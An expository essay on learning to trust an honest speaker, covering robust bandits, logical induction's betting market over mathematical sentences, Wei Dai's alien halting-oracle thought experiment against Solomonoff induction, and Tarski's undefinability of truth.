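Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, take up the question that the 2017 paper set aside. They find a special case in which a learner achieves about √T regret and runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome.

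A simpler and slower version of their learner shows the idea. Given a million rounds, it plays one arm throughout each block of 10,000. At first it treats almost no outcomes as possible. After each block it averages what it saw, and if the average is outside its current set of possibilities, it enlarges the set to include it. It then tries any arm for which it has no possible outcomes yet. If there is no such arm, it chooses the one whose worst outcome in the current set is best. Surprises can force it to enlarge the set only a small number of times.

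This learner may never find out which hypothesis is true. If the adversary uses only some of the outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, the learner can't tell the true hypothesis from a narrower one. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this does no harm, since the learner doesn't need to prepare for outcomes that never occur. It can still act as well as if it knew which hypothesis was true.

The tractable case is narrow. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. In a bandit problem, the agent also faces the same kind of choice in every round, while a speaker's honesty connects remarks made at very different times.

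### A forecast that obeys honesty

These results come close to capturing perfect honesty for a listener who hears each claim and then learns the truth. The listener may have no idea what the speaker will say next, but it will eventually consider each new claim almost certainly true. Kosoy's forecaster does this without assigning a probability to the rule that the speaker is always right. Her theorem concerns the distance between the forecasts and the set of distributions that the rule allows.

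We may not be able to recover that number from the probability the forecasts give to all future claims being true, because that probability can stay at zero however many claims have been correct. Suppose that after n correct claims, the forecast gives each later claim a 1/n probability of being false, independently of the others. This satisfies the conclusion of Kosoy's theorem. After 1,000 correct claims, the listener is 99.9% sure of the next one and about 90% sure that the next hundred will all be true, but gives the next 10,000 only about a 0.005% chance of all being true. After a million correct claims, it is 99% sure that the next 10,000 will all be true. In both cases, it is certain that the speaker will eventually be wrong.

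Kusum's predictor does somewhat better. Its rival assigns probability 1 to the copying rule holding forever, so the inequality between ξ and ν implies that ξ assigns this outcome a probability of at least 2^−(K + c). The probability never drops below that level as long as the speaker keeps being right. But if K + c is 50, the level is less than one in a quadrillion, and the bound doesn't imply that the probability will rise towards 1 for every possible series of claims.

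For weaker forms of honesty, the forecasts may contain even less. Suppose the listener hypothesizes that each claim has at least a 95% chance of being true, given everything that came before it. Both theorems cover this rule, and the listener will learn to assign each claim a probability of about 95% or more. But no finite record of true and false claims can prove or contradict the rule, so a bet on it could never be settled.

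## A betting market in mathematical sentences

Kosoy's forecaster can learn to trust each new claim a speaker makes while giving no probability to the rule that all her claims are true. A logical inductor puts a price on each claim and on the rule. The price of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and it serves as the reasoner's probability for that sentence. *Logical Induction* sets a single condition on these prices and derives many theorems from it, several of which apply to an honest speaker.

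### A day's trading

We can picture the reasoner's prices as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On day n the reasoner fills in column n. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists theorems. By day n it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to give sentences good prices long before the prover reaches them.

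A trader is a strategy for calculating how many shares to buy or sell from the prices so far, including today's. It has to be efficient, meaning the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *Logical Induction* gives an example of one day's orders, in which the third sentence is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

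| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 shares | −$3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 shares | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 share | +$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47. Once the prover has listed "1 + 1 = 2", the first four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the next three. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on it and makes 53 cents overall. If it is false, the trader makes $1.53.

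Until the prover settles a sentence, we count both outcomes as possible. We therefore value a trader's holdings in every case that agrees with the theorems proved so far and obeys the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it, though it can still lose a limited amount of money to a trader.

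Traders can profit even from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5. Once the prover lists "A or B", A and B can't both be false, so the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

### How the market sets its prices

The market has to set today's prices in a way that accounts for how the traders will react to them. With a single trader, the market can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between $0 and $1. If this leaves every price unchanged, the trader is buying only at $1 and selling only at $0, so it can't make a profit.

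As with Kosoy's gamblers, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

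A program can find nearly right prices by trying one list after another until the trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Over all the days, the trader then gains less than $1.

To deal with every efficient trader at once, the construction makes copies of each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they might lose more than its budget. It then combines the copies into one firm, in which the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars starts on day k and has a weight of 2^−(k+b). If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. But the market sets its prices so that the firm never gains as much as $1.

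### Buying what Carol says

Let Carol be a program that makes one claim about arithmetic each day, quickly enough for traders to keep up. Suppose the prover eventually confirms every claim, though each proof may take years.

The honesty trader starts with $1. When Carol makes a claim that costs less than 95 cents, the trader buys one share, waits for the proof and collects $1 before buying again. If her claim on day 10 costs 80 cents and the prover reaches it on day 4,000, the trader makes 20 cents. It never risks more than its first dollar. If Carol's new claims cost less than 95 cents infinitely often, the trader's profit would have no limit, and it would exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited, so after some day every new claim must cost at least 95 cents as soon as she makes it. The same argument works for any price below $1.

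*Logical Induction* illustrates this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave results without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's results, Hardy begins to trust the new ones, even when their proofs are far beyond him.

Traders can also run Carol ahead of the current day. On day n, one trader can buy the sentences she will claim on day n², and another can buy those she will claim on day 10n³ + 3. Alice's hypothesis in Kosoy's game had a fixed limit of 1,000 steps, but here any limit that grows like a power of n has its own trader, and the market eventually learns from each of them. The guarantee doesn't cover Carol's claims on day 2ⁿ, because an efficient trader may not be able to run her that far by day n.

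If nobody can work out the answers in time, prices come to reflect how often the answer is yes. Suppose the answer to 70% of Bob's questions is yes, the prover eventually settles all of them, and no efficient strategy can pick out a group of questions with a different proportion of yes answers. Then the price of "yes" on each new question approaches 70 cents.

The honesty trader bets only on what Carol has claimed. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski compares traders to Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses for this reason. But a trader doesn't have to make predictions at all. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the other, whatever the sentence means.

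But the honesty trader depends on the prover. If Carol makes a true claim that PA can't prove, the trader's share never pays out, and the price of that claim settles somewhere below $1, no matter how good her record is. If someone later reveals the right answers, as in Alice's games, we can add them to the prover's list, provided that a program could produce the whole list.

### A price for honesty

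The honesty trader does not need a sentence that describes Carol as honest. But for every sentence X, the market also has a price for "if Carol ever claims X, then X". No single sentence of arithmetic can express all of these, so the market has to represent perfect honesty as an infinite list of sentences.

An endless list of sentences could easily end up with a probability of zero. If the market gave each sentence an independent probability of 50%, the probability that the first twenty were all true would be about one in a million, and the probability that the whole list was true would be zero. A theorem in *Logical Induction* rules this out for any list that a program can produce and that is consistent with the prover's theory. For each such list, the market's limiting prices for the sentences all stay at or above a single fixed amount greater than zero.

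To apply this to Carol, let the nth sentence on the list be "the first n honesty sentences are all true". Each sentence implies the ones before it, so their limiting prices never rise as n increases. If Carol really is honest, every sentence on the list is true of the ordinary numbers, so the list is consistent. The theorem then implies that these prices all stay above some fixed positive level. The market must therefore end up giving her perfect honesty at least that probability.

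The proof for a single sentence shows roughly why this works. A trader with $1 spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1 in total. As long as the prover can't refute the sentence, all those shares could pay out. No trader can exploit the market this way, so the price must stay above some positive level.

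The theorem doesn't specify how high that level is, and consistency is a weaker condition than honesty. Suppose Carol's only claim is "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, she is wrong, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't refute her claim, so her honesty list is still consistent with PA and keeps a positive price forever. If she instead claims that 1 + 1 = 3, the prover will eventually refute the claim and the price of her honesty will go to zero.

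The price also doesn't have to approach $1 as Carol's record improves. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a general law should approach certainty as it sees all the law's instances. According to *Logical Induction*, no computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can always meet this standard.

The market can become nearly certain that the prover won't catch Carol within a time limit, even a very long one. Consider a program that runs Carol and the prover side by side and stops if the prover refutes something she has claimed. If Carol is honest and PA proves nothing false, the program never stops. *Logical Induction* proves that, for any such program and any computable function f, the market's probability on day n that the program stops within f(n) steps approaches zero as n grows. The function can be 10ⁿ or one that grows much faster. But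 if PA can't prove that the program runs forever, the price of "the prover will never catch Carol" still settles below $1.

Alice had no hypothesis beyond her 1,000-step limit. The market assigns probabilities near 1 to statements with longer and longer time limits, and a probability above zero to a statement with no limit.

### Supposing that she is honest

We can also calculate the market's probability for a sentence X, assuming Carol is honest. As in ordinary probability, we divide the price of "X and Carol is honest" by the price of "Carol is honest". On day n, we use only the first n honesty sentences.

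On a particular day, this can give a probability above 100%. If the market's prices don't yet reflect how "and" works for these sentences, "X and Carol is honest" might cost 12 cents while "Carol is honest" costs 1 cent, which makes the conditional probability 1,200%. The definition in *Logical Induction* caps the value at 100%.

The paper proves, though, that the conditional prices behave well in the long run, forming a logical inductor for the larger theory in which all the honesty sentences are axioms. Everything Carol will ever claim is a theorem of that theory. PA can prove that she makes a claim by running her, and the honesty axiom for that claim then implies the claim itself. Suppose an efficient program can list sentences that Carol will confirm only after enormous delays. Conditional on her honesty, the market's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even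 if she won't get to that sentence for 10ⁿ days.

The theorem requires such a program to exist. If Carol's future claims follow no pattern that an efficient program can find, assuming she is honest won't let the market predict on day 200 what she will say on day 10^200.

### When honesty and the claims disagree

Suppose that on some day "Carol will claim X" costs 95 cents, "if Carol ever claims X, then X" costs 90 cents, and X itself costs 60 cents. These prices are inconsistent, because the first two imply that X has a probability of at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1, or 85%.

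A trader can sell one share in each of the first two sentences, buy one share of X, and keep $1.25 in cash. It then makes at least 25 cents, whatever happens:

| Case | Owes on the two shares sold | Receives from X | Final profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carol claims X, and X is true | $2 | $1 | $0.25 |
| Carol claims X, and X is false | $1 | $0 | $0.25 |
| Carol never claims X, and X is true | $1 | $1 | $1.25 |
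| Carol never claims X, and X is false | $1 | $0 | $0.25 |

This trader doesn't need to understand X or wait for the prover. If an efficient program can list infinitely many groups of three sentences like this one, the shortfall in the market's prices for them must approach zero. Traders like this connect the price of honesty to the prices of Carol's claims.

But nothing guarantees that the prices are consistent with each other on any particular day. *Logical Induction* points out that we could take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor. We could even do this to all of the first billion days.

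The construction also allows a very slow start. Suppose the honesty trader is number 20 on the list of traders, so that its copies with different budgets have a total weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million. The firm as a whole gains less than $1, and its other members' weighted losses total at most $2, so the honesty trader can make up to about $3 million before the firm's limit stops it. If it makes 5 cents on each underpriced claim, it can trade on about 63 million of them before then. The trader would probably be much further down a list of all efficient strategies, and each extra place doubles these figures. We can't convert them into a number of days, because the trader has to wait for proofs, and no program can calculate in general how long they will take.

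### Consistent or computable, but not both

The market escapes Demski's argument about the honest speaker because its prices on any one day don't have to obey the laws of probability.

Suppose the market charges 56 cents for the hypothesis that Carol will recite all the theorems of PA in a certain order, and nearly $1 for each honesty sentence considered so far. A Bayesian would immediately have to give every theorem a probability of around 56% or more. But in the market the paper constructs, all but finitely many sentences have a price of zero on any given day, including infinitely many theorems that Carol would recite. A program can check whether today's price for any sentence is above 50 cents, but this test will miss most theorems.

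The limiting prices are perfectly consistent, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every refutable sentence, so no program can compute them. A program can compute a sentence's price on any given day, but in general it can't tell how close that price is to the limit.

This also affects P(X | honesty), which Demski showed would be uncomputable for a Bayesian who gave honesty any positive probability. The market can compute a version of it every day, and only the limit of those daily values is uncomputable.

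The price of each sentence settles, so a troll who chooses the order of the proofs can't move it up and down forever. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time.

### Learning that X without learning how

Demski expects a logical inductor to learn the right response to Monty Hall even if it receives only the fact that there is a goat behind door 3. A repeated version of the game shows how this could happen.

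Suppose the game takes place every day, and hard-to-predict digits of pi determine where the car is and which door the host opens when he has a choice. On days when the prover reports a goat behind door 3, the sentence "the car is behind door 2" might at first cost 50 cents. A trader who always buys it wins two times out of three and makes about 17 cents a game on average. This profit can't continue indefinitely, so the price has to approach 67 cents. If the host always opened door 3 when it had a goat, the trader would win only half the time and the price could stay at 50 cents. The market reaches the right price for either host without a model of the host, but only over many games, and there is no guarantee for a single game.

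In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski considers the interpretation that the traders are implicitly conditioning on the fact that the market observed X, but thinks it is a stretch.

He developed the case for learning without Bayes' rule later in 2020, in *Radical Probabilism*. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied that learning always means becoming certain of some proposition. In Jeffrey's example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green. There may be no sentence that describes exactly what the person saw, and so nothing they can condition on using Bayes' rule. A radical probabilist allows beliefs to change like this, as long as the changes don't expose the agent to predictable losses.

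The same can happen when an agent thinks. A logical inductor may raise the price of X from 60 to 70 cents because one trader has become richer, even though the prover has listed nothing about X. But its prices can't change arbitrarily. *Logical Induction* proves that the market learns to match today's price to the average price it expects on a later day. If it expects to charge 95 cents for Carol's claims next month, it learns to charge about 95 cents now. Unlike Jeffrey's agent, which obeys the laws of probability at every moment, a logical inductor obeys them fully only in the limit.

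### Is this what Demski asked for?

The market comes close to an agent that explicitly suspects perfect honesty and reasons about it using tractable approximations. It assigns the honesty list a positive probability in the limit, while simple traders buy Carol's claims and compare prices.

It can also handle the bet he proposed. Suppose the prover has listed X, and we want to predict what Carol would say about it. The honesty sentence for "not X" then means "Carol will never claim not-X". If it costs 90 cents, "Carol will claim not-X" should cost at most 10 cents. If the two prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by selling both sentences, since at most one can pay out. Over many such questions, the market's prices for Carol's future answers must come to agree with its prices for her honesty.

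The approximations are tractable only for the traders. The market searches through possible price lists and checks each one against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm is trading. With 100 sentences, there are about 10^30 combinations. *Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as impractical and presents it as a theoretical model, like Solomonoff's predictor. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the computation the market needs, but the market would also learn fewer patterns.

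It is also hard to tell how the suspicion affects a particular belief. The honesty trader makes the same trades whether perfect honesty is priced at 1 cent or 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. If the price of one of Carol's claims rises, we may not be able to tell whether it rose because she is probably honest or because some unrelated strategy made money.

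A logical inductor also has no procedure for choosing what to think about. It could supply some of the probabilities Alice needs to decide whether to give up 0.1 points to run another 500 steps of her model, but it can't make that decision for her.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality deals directly with decisions. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one nothing, so that a guess is worth 0.5. One rule is to buy the extra steps whenever Carol hasn't answered yet. If the steps reveal her answer 40% of the time and she is always right, following this rule earns an average of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6 points, where the 0.1 is for the extra steps. The rule's estimate of 0.6 is more than the agent expects from guessing, so the agent has to keep testing the rule. The tests confirm the estimate, and over a long series of questions the agent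 learns to do at least as well as the rule.

This agent would eventually buy the extra steps, as Demski's ideal agent might, but it would do so because similar purchases had been worthwhile before. It would not need a sentence about Carol's honesty, or a price for one.

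## A black box said to solve the halting problem

The betting market could put a price on Carol's honesty because she was a program that the prover could run to confirm her claims. In *is induction unformalizable?*, a 2005 message to a mailing list he ran, Wei Dai described a source of answers that no program could imitate. Aliens contact Earth and report that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that they say use these laws to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Each box takes one question an hour. The aliens supply a free sample, but nobody may open it.

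Scientists test the sample every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people are ready to buy, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It reasons with Solomonoff's mixture of programs, and no program can answer every halting question correctly. The AI therefore gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and attributes the box's record to chance. Dai thought that enough evidence would stop people from rejecting the claim, and that Solomonoff induction must therefore leave out part of what we mean by learning from experience.

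### Where the zero comes from

If the box is genuine, every program that tries to predict its answers will eventually make a mistake or stop answering, because a program that never did either would itself solve the halting problem. At any given moment, some programs still match all the answers so far, for example because they store those answers in a table, but each of them will eventually fail too.

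The AI would do better than chance, though. Suppose the scientists ask about the first million programs in some standard order. A program can reproduce all the answers given only the number of the million that stop. It can run them side by side until that many have stopped, then answer "runs forever" for the rest. A number up to a million takes 20 bits to write down. Solomonoff's predictor therefore loses little more than 20 bits over the million answers, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the program, while someone tossing a coin would lose a million bits. So the AI would predict nearly all of the answers well, but only because it runs Solomonoff's predictor, which no ordinary computer can. Its total loss would also keep growing, to about 30 bits over a billion answers, about 40 over a trillion, and so on.

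Letting the hypotheses use a halting box would allow them to describe the aliens' product, but it wouldn't remove the flaw. By Turing's argument, none of these stronger programs can decide which programs of their kind stop. If the aliens came back with a box that solved this problem, the new mixture would give it a probability of zero. Dai pointed out that the same happens with any type of computer, because there is always a more powerful type that the mixture leaves out.

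He had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by measuring simplicity in the language of set theory, which can describe far more than programs can compute. If the language has n symbols, a description l symbols long would add n^−l to the weight of whatever it describes. But he realised that this also gives zero weight to a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory, because such a device has no finite description in set theory.

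### Yudkowsky's reply

Dai (2009) returned to the question on another mailing list in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a reply to Demski. Demski had objected to Solomonoff's mixture because an uncomputable universe is conceivable, even if unlikely.

Yudkowsky answered that the mixture is meant to predict the universe as well as any computable method can, and doesn't assume that the universe itself is computable. If someone's reasoning about the box is computable, the mixture contains that reasoning, even if the person is thinking about uncomputable physics.

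Suppose a scientist believes the aliens, and a 1,000-bit program could reproduce the probabilities she gives to future observations. The bound on Solomonoff's losses implies that the AI's total loss will never exceed hers by more than about 1,000 bits, whether or not the box is genuine. So even if she is right about the box and the AI is wrong to give it zero probability, her advantage in predicting what they both see is limited.

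Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't beat the mixture in a prediction game, but he looked for other games in which the mixture would do badly. In one, someone with a machine that can compute uncomputable functions works out which symbol Solomonoff's predictor gives the higher probability, then always makes the other symbol come next, so the predictor is wrong every time. A rival that always predicts 0 is right whenever Solomonoff's predictor gives 1 the higher probability. This happens infinitely often, so the rival's lead in correct answers grows without limit.

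Yudkowsky replied that we should score the probabilities, which would approach 50%. Suppose the mixture gives a starting weight of 2^−20 to a predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. The mixture can then lose at most 20 bits more than this predictor. Each time the mixture gives the wrong symbol a probability of 51% or more, it loses at least 0.029 bits more than the predictor does, so this can happen at most 686 times. Yudkowsky also thought the game was unfair, since an opponent who can predict you perfectly can make any decision procedure look foolish. He asked for a more natural example.

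### Betting on numbers that nobody can compute

Dai's next examples used the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the longest running time of any program of size n that eventually stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. Suppose a person thinks the next symbol has a 1/BB(100) chance of being 0, and a correct $1 bet on 0 pays BB(101) dollars. She can't work out BB(100) or BB(101), but she knows that BB(101) is larger, so the bet is worth more than it costs. She can therefore decide by a computable procedure to take the bet, even though her probabilities aren't computable.

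Demski suggested treating such a belief as an incompletely specified probability distribution, about which the person's logic can prove some facts but not others. This resembles the incomplete hypotheses that Kosoy later defined.

Dai imagined a game with no opponent, based on a fixed sequence of blocks of 1s with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on, with a single 0 after each block. In every round, a player can choose 1 and get a sure 2^−100 points, or choose 0 and get a whole point if the next symbol is 0. The zeros soon become so rare that choosing 1 every time is best, and a person who knows how the sequence works can prove this. An agent using Solomonoff's mixture will sometimes choose 0 anyway, because it gives a 0 more than a 2^−100 chance in any round with a short enough description. One such round comes when the current run of 1s is exactly twice as long as the previous block.

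The bound on total loss doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the mixture can put a little probability on zeros that don't come and make up the loss when a real one does, much as it could offset its losses on the copied bits in the earlier sequence. So Dai did find a case without an adversary where the mixture makes worse decisions than a person could. But each mistake loses only 2^−100 points, and the example depends on a sequence that no program could produce.

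Demski accepted Yudkowsky's point that any better prior would still have to run on a computer in approximate form, so it couldn't strictly beat Solomonoff's. But he hoped it could have other good properties, including "explicit recognition of a halting oracle in the environment", given enough evidence. (An "oracle" is a device like the aliens' box.) In 2020 he wished for something very similar, an agent that explicitly suspects perfect honesty.

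### What the box's record can teach

Whether the AI can learn from the box depends on which bet we offer it. Suppose the box answers that program Q runs forever and that program R stops.

| Bet | Observation that would win it | Observation that would lose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q will still be running in an hour | Q is running in an hour | Q stops within the hour |
| Q will never stop | None | Q stops at any time |
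| R will stop | R stops at any time | None |
| All the box's answers are right | None | A program stops after the box answered "runs forever" |

For some programs, a proof could settle the second or third bet. But in general, watching Q run can never confirm that it won't stop, and watching R run can never show that the box was wrong about it, because R might still stop later. The last bet is even harder to settle, because some of the box's possible mistakes would never show up.

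The first bet is the easiest to learn. A commenter on Dai's later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, describes a suitable rule. The agent asks the box about each new program. If the box answers "runs forever", the agent assigns zero probability to the program stopping at any step. If the box answers "stops", the agent assigns a small probability to the program stopping at each step. The commenter would also mix in a fallback method in case the box is wrong.

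Suppose a forecaster who ignores the box gives every program a 10% chance of stopping within the next hour. Each time a program keeps running after the box answered "runs forever", the forecaster loses 0.152 bits and the rule loses nothing. If the rule starts with only 2^−100 times the forecaster's weight, it catches up after 658 of these programs. Solomonoff's mixture contains this rule, and a much more limited agent's set of hypotheses can contain it too, because the agent only has to look up the box's answer. Like a rule that copies the previous bit, it predicts well without explaining where the answers come from.

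But these successes don't show that the box solves the halting problem. It could be an ordinary but extremely fast computer that runs each program for 10^100 steps and answers "runs forever" if the program hasn't stopped by then. To expose it, the scientists would need a program that they know stops, but only after more than 10^100 steps. They may be able to construct some programs like this and prove that they stop, but a box with a higher limit, or with a list of those programs, would pass these tests too. For any finite set of tests, some ordinary computer could pass them all.

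Suppose a person initially gives the genuine box and a particular fake the same probability. As long as both would give the same answers to the scientists' questions, the person must keep the two probabilities equal. The record of answers can make both much more likely than a box that guesses, and it can rule out fakes with low limits. So it can support a person's suspicion that the box is genuine, if they initially gave that some probability. The AI gave it zero probability, and no record could raise that.

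### A thousand digits on a sheet of paper

Suppose the aliens instead sell us a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first 1,000 binary digits of Chaitin's omega. This number is the probability that a program will stop if we choose its bits by tossing a coin. No complete program may be the beginning of another. Each program that stops then adds 2^−n to omega, where n is its length in bits.

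The sheet contains many of the box's answers in a very compact form. Suppose omega begins 0.101 in binary, which puts it between 0.625 and 0.75. We run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that stop. Once the total reaches 0.625, no other three-bit program can stop, because it would add 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75. Similarly, 1,000 correct digits would let us determine whether each program of up to 1,000 bits stops, although the computation would take far longer than anyone could wait.

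No program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print these digits, but a short program can copy them from the sheet. Solomonoff's predictor has seen the sheet, so after enough digits have turned out to be right, it can give the sheet's next digit a probability above 50%. If it had seen only the verified digits, it would have to give each new one a probability of about 50%, however many came before.

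Suppose the copying program starts with a millionth of the weight of one that treats the verified digits as coin tosses. Each matching digit doubles the copying program's relative weight. After 20 matches the two weights are about equal, and after 30 the copying program has about a thousand times the weight of the other. The predictor then gives the next digit on the sheet about a 99.95% chance of being right. So Solomonoff's predictor can learn to predict later verified digits by copying them from the sheet.

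The predictor may not receive enough digits to favor the copying program, because omega's digits are very hard to verify. If mathematicians managed to check only ten, the copying program would still have only about a thousandth of the other's weight. A person who trusted the aliens might be much more confident by then. But the predictor might give the copying program more weight from the start if its earlier data included many other people copying correct numbers from documents.

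The predictor can only predict that the 900th digit would match if somebody checked it. It makes no prediction about whether the digit is right if nobody ever does. A person who believes the sheet thinks the digit is right either way, so the two differ in what they believe, but no bet on their observations will reveal the difference.

### A device that is right about everything in arithmetic

Suppose the aliens offer a device that answers any question in the language of arithmetic, including whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. The halting box was a problem because no program could match it, but this device is a problem even if we don't require hypotheses to be programs.

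The logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic can't define its own truth. If we give every sentence a code number, formulas about numbers can describe sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) states the theorem that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. Suppose there were such a formula, True(x). A standard technique lets us construct a sentence G equivalent to "True does not hold of the code number of G". If G is true, then True doesn't hold of its code number, and if G is false, then True does. Both cases contradict our assumption about True.

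The formula "the device answers yes to sentence number x" would be of this kind, so no formula of arithmetic can describe what the device does.

Tarski's theorem also explains why the betting market needed an infinite list of sentences for Carol's honesty. We can write "if Carol claims that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime". To cover all her claims at once, we need a sentence like "for every sentence x, if Carol claims x, then x is true". The last three words require a formula that picks out the true sentences, and arithmetic doesn't have one.

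### Honesty up to a level

Arithmetic can, however, define truth for sentences of limited complexity. Logicians measure this complexity by how often a sentence switches between "there is a number" and "for every number". A Σ₁ sentence means that there is a number with some property that a program can check. For example, "program Q stops" means that there is a number of steps after which Q has stopped. A Π₁ sentence, such as "Q runs forever", means that every number has such a property. A Σ₂ sentence has the form "there is a number x such that for every number y…", and each further switch raises the level by one. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that we can define truth for each of these classes, but not for all arithmetical formulas together.

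A Σ₁ sentence is true if a program that searches for the number the sentence says exists eventually finds it, so "this Σ₁ sentence is true" means that a certain program stops, which arithmetic can express. A Π₁ sentence is true if a search for a counterexample never stops. A Σ₂ sentence is true if some choice of x turns the rest of it into a true Π₁ sentence, so this definition builds on the one for Π₁ sentences.

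These partial definitions don't lead to Tarski's contradiction. We can still construct a sentence equivalent to "this is not a true Σ₃ sentence", but that sentence isn't Σ₃, so it is true.

We can therefore write "every Σ₃ claim that Carol will ever make is true" as a single sentence of arithmetic, with no time limit. We can do the same for any other level. As with Alice's time limits, every claim falls within some level, but no single level covers all claims.

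Every answer the halting box gives is a Σ₁ or Π₁ claim, so one sentence of arithmetic can express that a given record of answers, however long, is entirely right. A formula of arithmetic can also define the answers a perfect box would give. So the AI gave the genuine box a probability of zero only because its hypotheses had to be programs. If the AI had measured simplicity by the length of a description in arithmetic, much as Dai once proposed with set theory, it would have given the genuine box a positive probability from the start. But such a mixture would be even harder to compute than Solomonoff's.

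Assigning probabilities is harder than stating the hypothesis. Mercier and colleagues examine a theory by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every true sentence of arithmetic has a probability of 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because "has a probability of 1" would then define truth. If only true Σₙ sentences must have a probability of 1, a formula can define suitable probabilities. But Mercier and colleagues note that a program can compute them only if the sentences set a limit on every number they mention, as in "there is a factor of 91 between 2 and 50". They consider this restriction much too severe. Their alternative requires a probability of 1 only for provable sentences. A formula can define its probabilities, but a program still can't compute them.

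We could instead add a symbol to the language that means "is a true sentence of arithmetic". The enlarged language can describe the aliens' device, but it can't define truth for its own sentences, some of which contain the new symbol. The aliens could therefore offer a better device that decides those sentences as well. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks for a method that gives a positive probability to such a device for every formal language, or a good reason to give some of these devices zero.

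One commenter suggested this was because the device is impossible. If it could answer every question about the universe, we could ask it whether it was about to answer "no" to this question, and neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. Dai replied that his device answers questions about a particular logic and doesn't have to answer questions about itself. It could exist in a universe too complicated for that logic to describe, and an agent ought to be able to conceive of that. The commenter's argument rules out a device that answers every question, but it doesn't seem to rule out Dai's more limited one.

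### The smallest number with too little probability

Dai's 2009 message also contained an argument that doesn't involve a device. Suppose someone proposes a distribution P as a universal prior, and let x be the smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below 1/10^100. Such a number exists because the probabilities of all the numbers add up to at most 1. We have described x in a few words, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions ought to give it a much higher probability. Since P doesn't, P isn't universal. The same argument, with a different x, works against any replacement for P.

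Dai adapted this from Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". That phrase has fifty-seven letters, so it seems to define the number in fewer than sixty. Dai used a probability far smaller than 1/10^100, whose denominator is a power tower of more than seven trillion 3s.

Demski questioned whether description length alone should determine a prior. Dai answered with a version that doesn't need this assumption. For any distribution definable at one level of Tarski's hierarchy of languages, he constructed another that is definable at most one level higher. The second distribution gives some numbers more probability than the first does, by factors that exceed any fixed bound.

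Several commenters on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raised the simpler objection that a description of x has to include a description of P. If P is Solomonoff's mixture, the description of x can still be short, but no program can use it to find x, so it doesn't count as a description by Solomonoff's standard. Dai replied that we can't be sure physics rules out building a machine that finds x and shows it to us.

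This reply makes the argument depend on how seriously we take uncomputable machines, which was already the question about the halting box. Berry's number is less troublesome than the box in one respect, because P can give x a very small positive probability. About 332 bits of good evidence would overcome odds of 10^100 to one. With Dai's original number, nobody could ever collect enough evidence, so the probability might as well be zero.

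### A language that contains its own probabilities

At a 2013 workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain a formula for its own truth, but it can contain a symbol for the probabilities that an agent gives to its sentences, including sentences that use the symbol.

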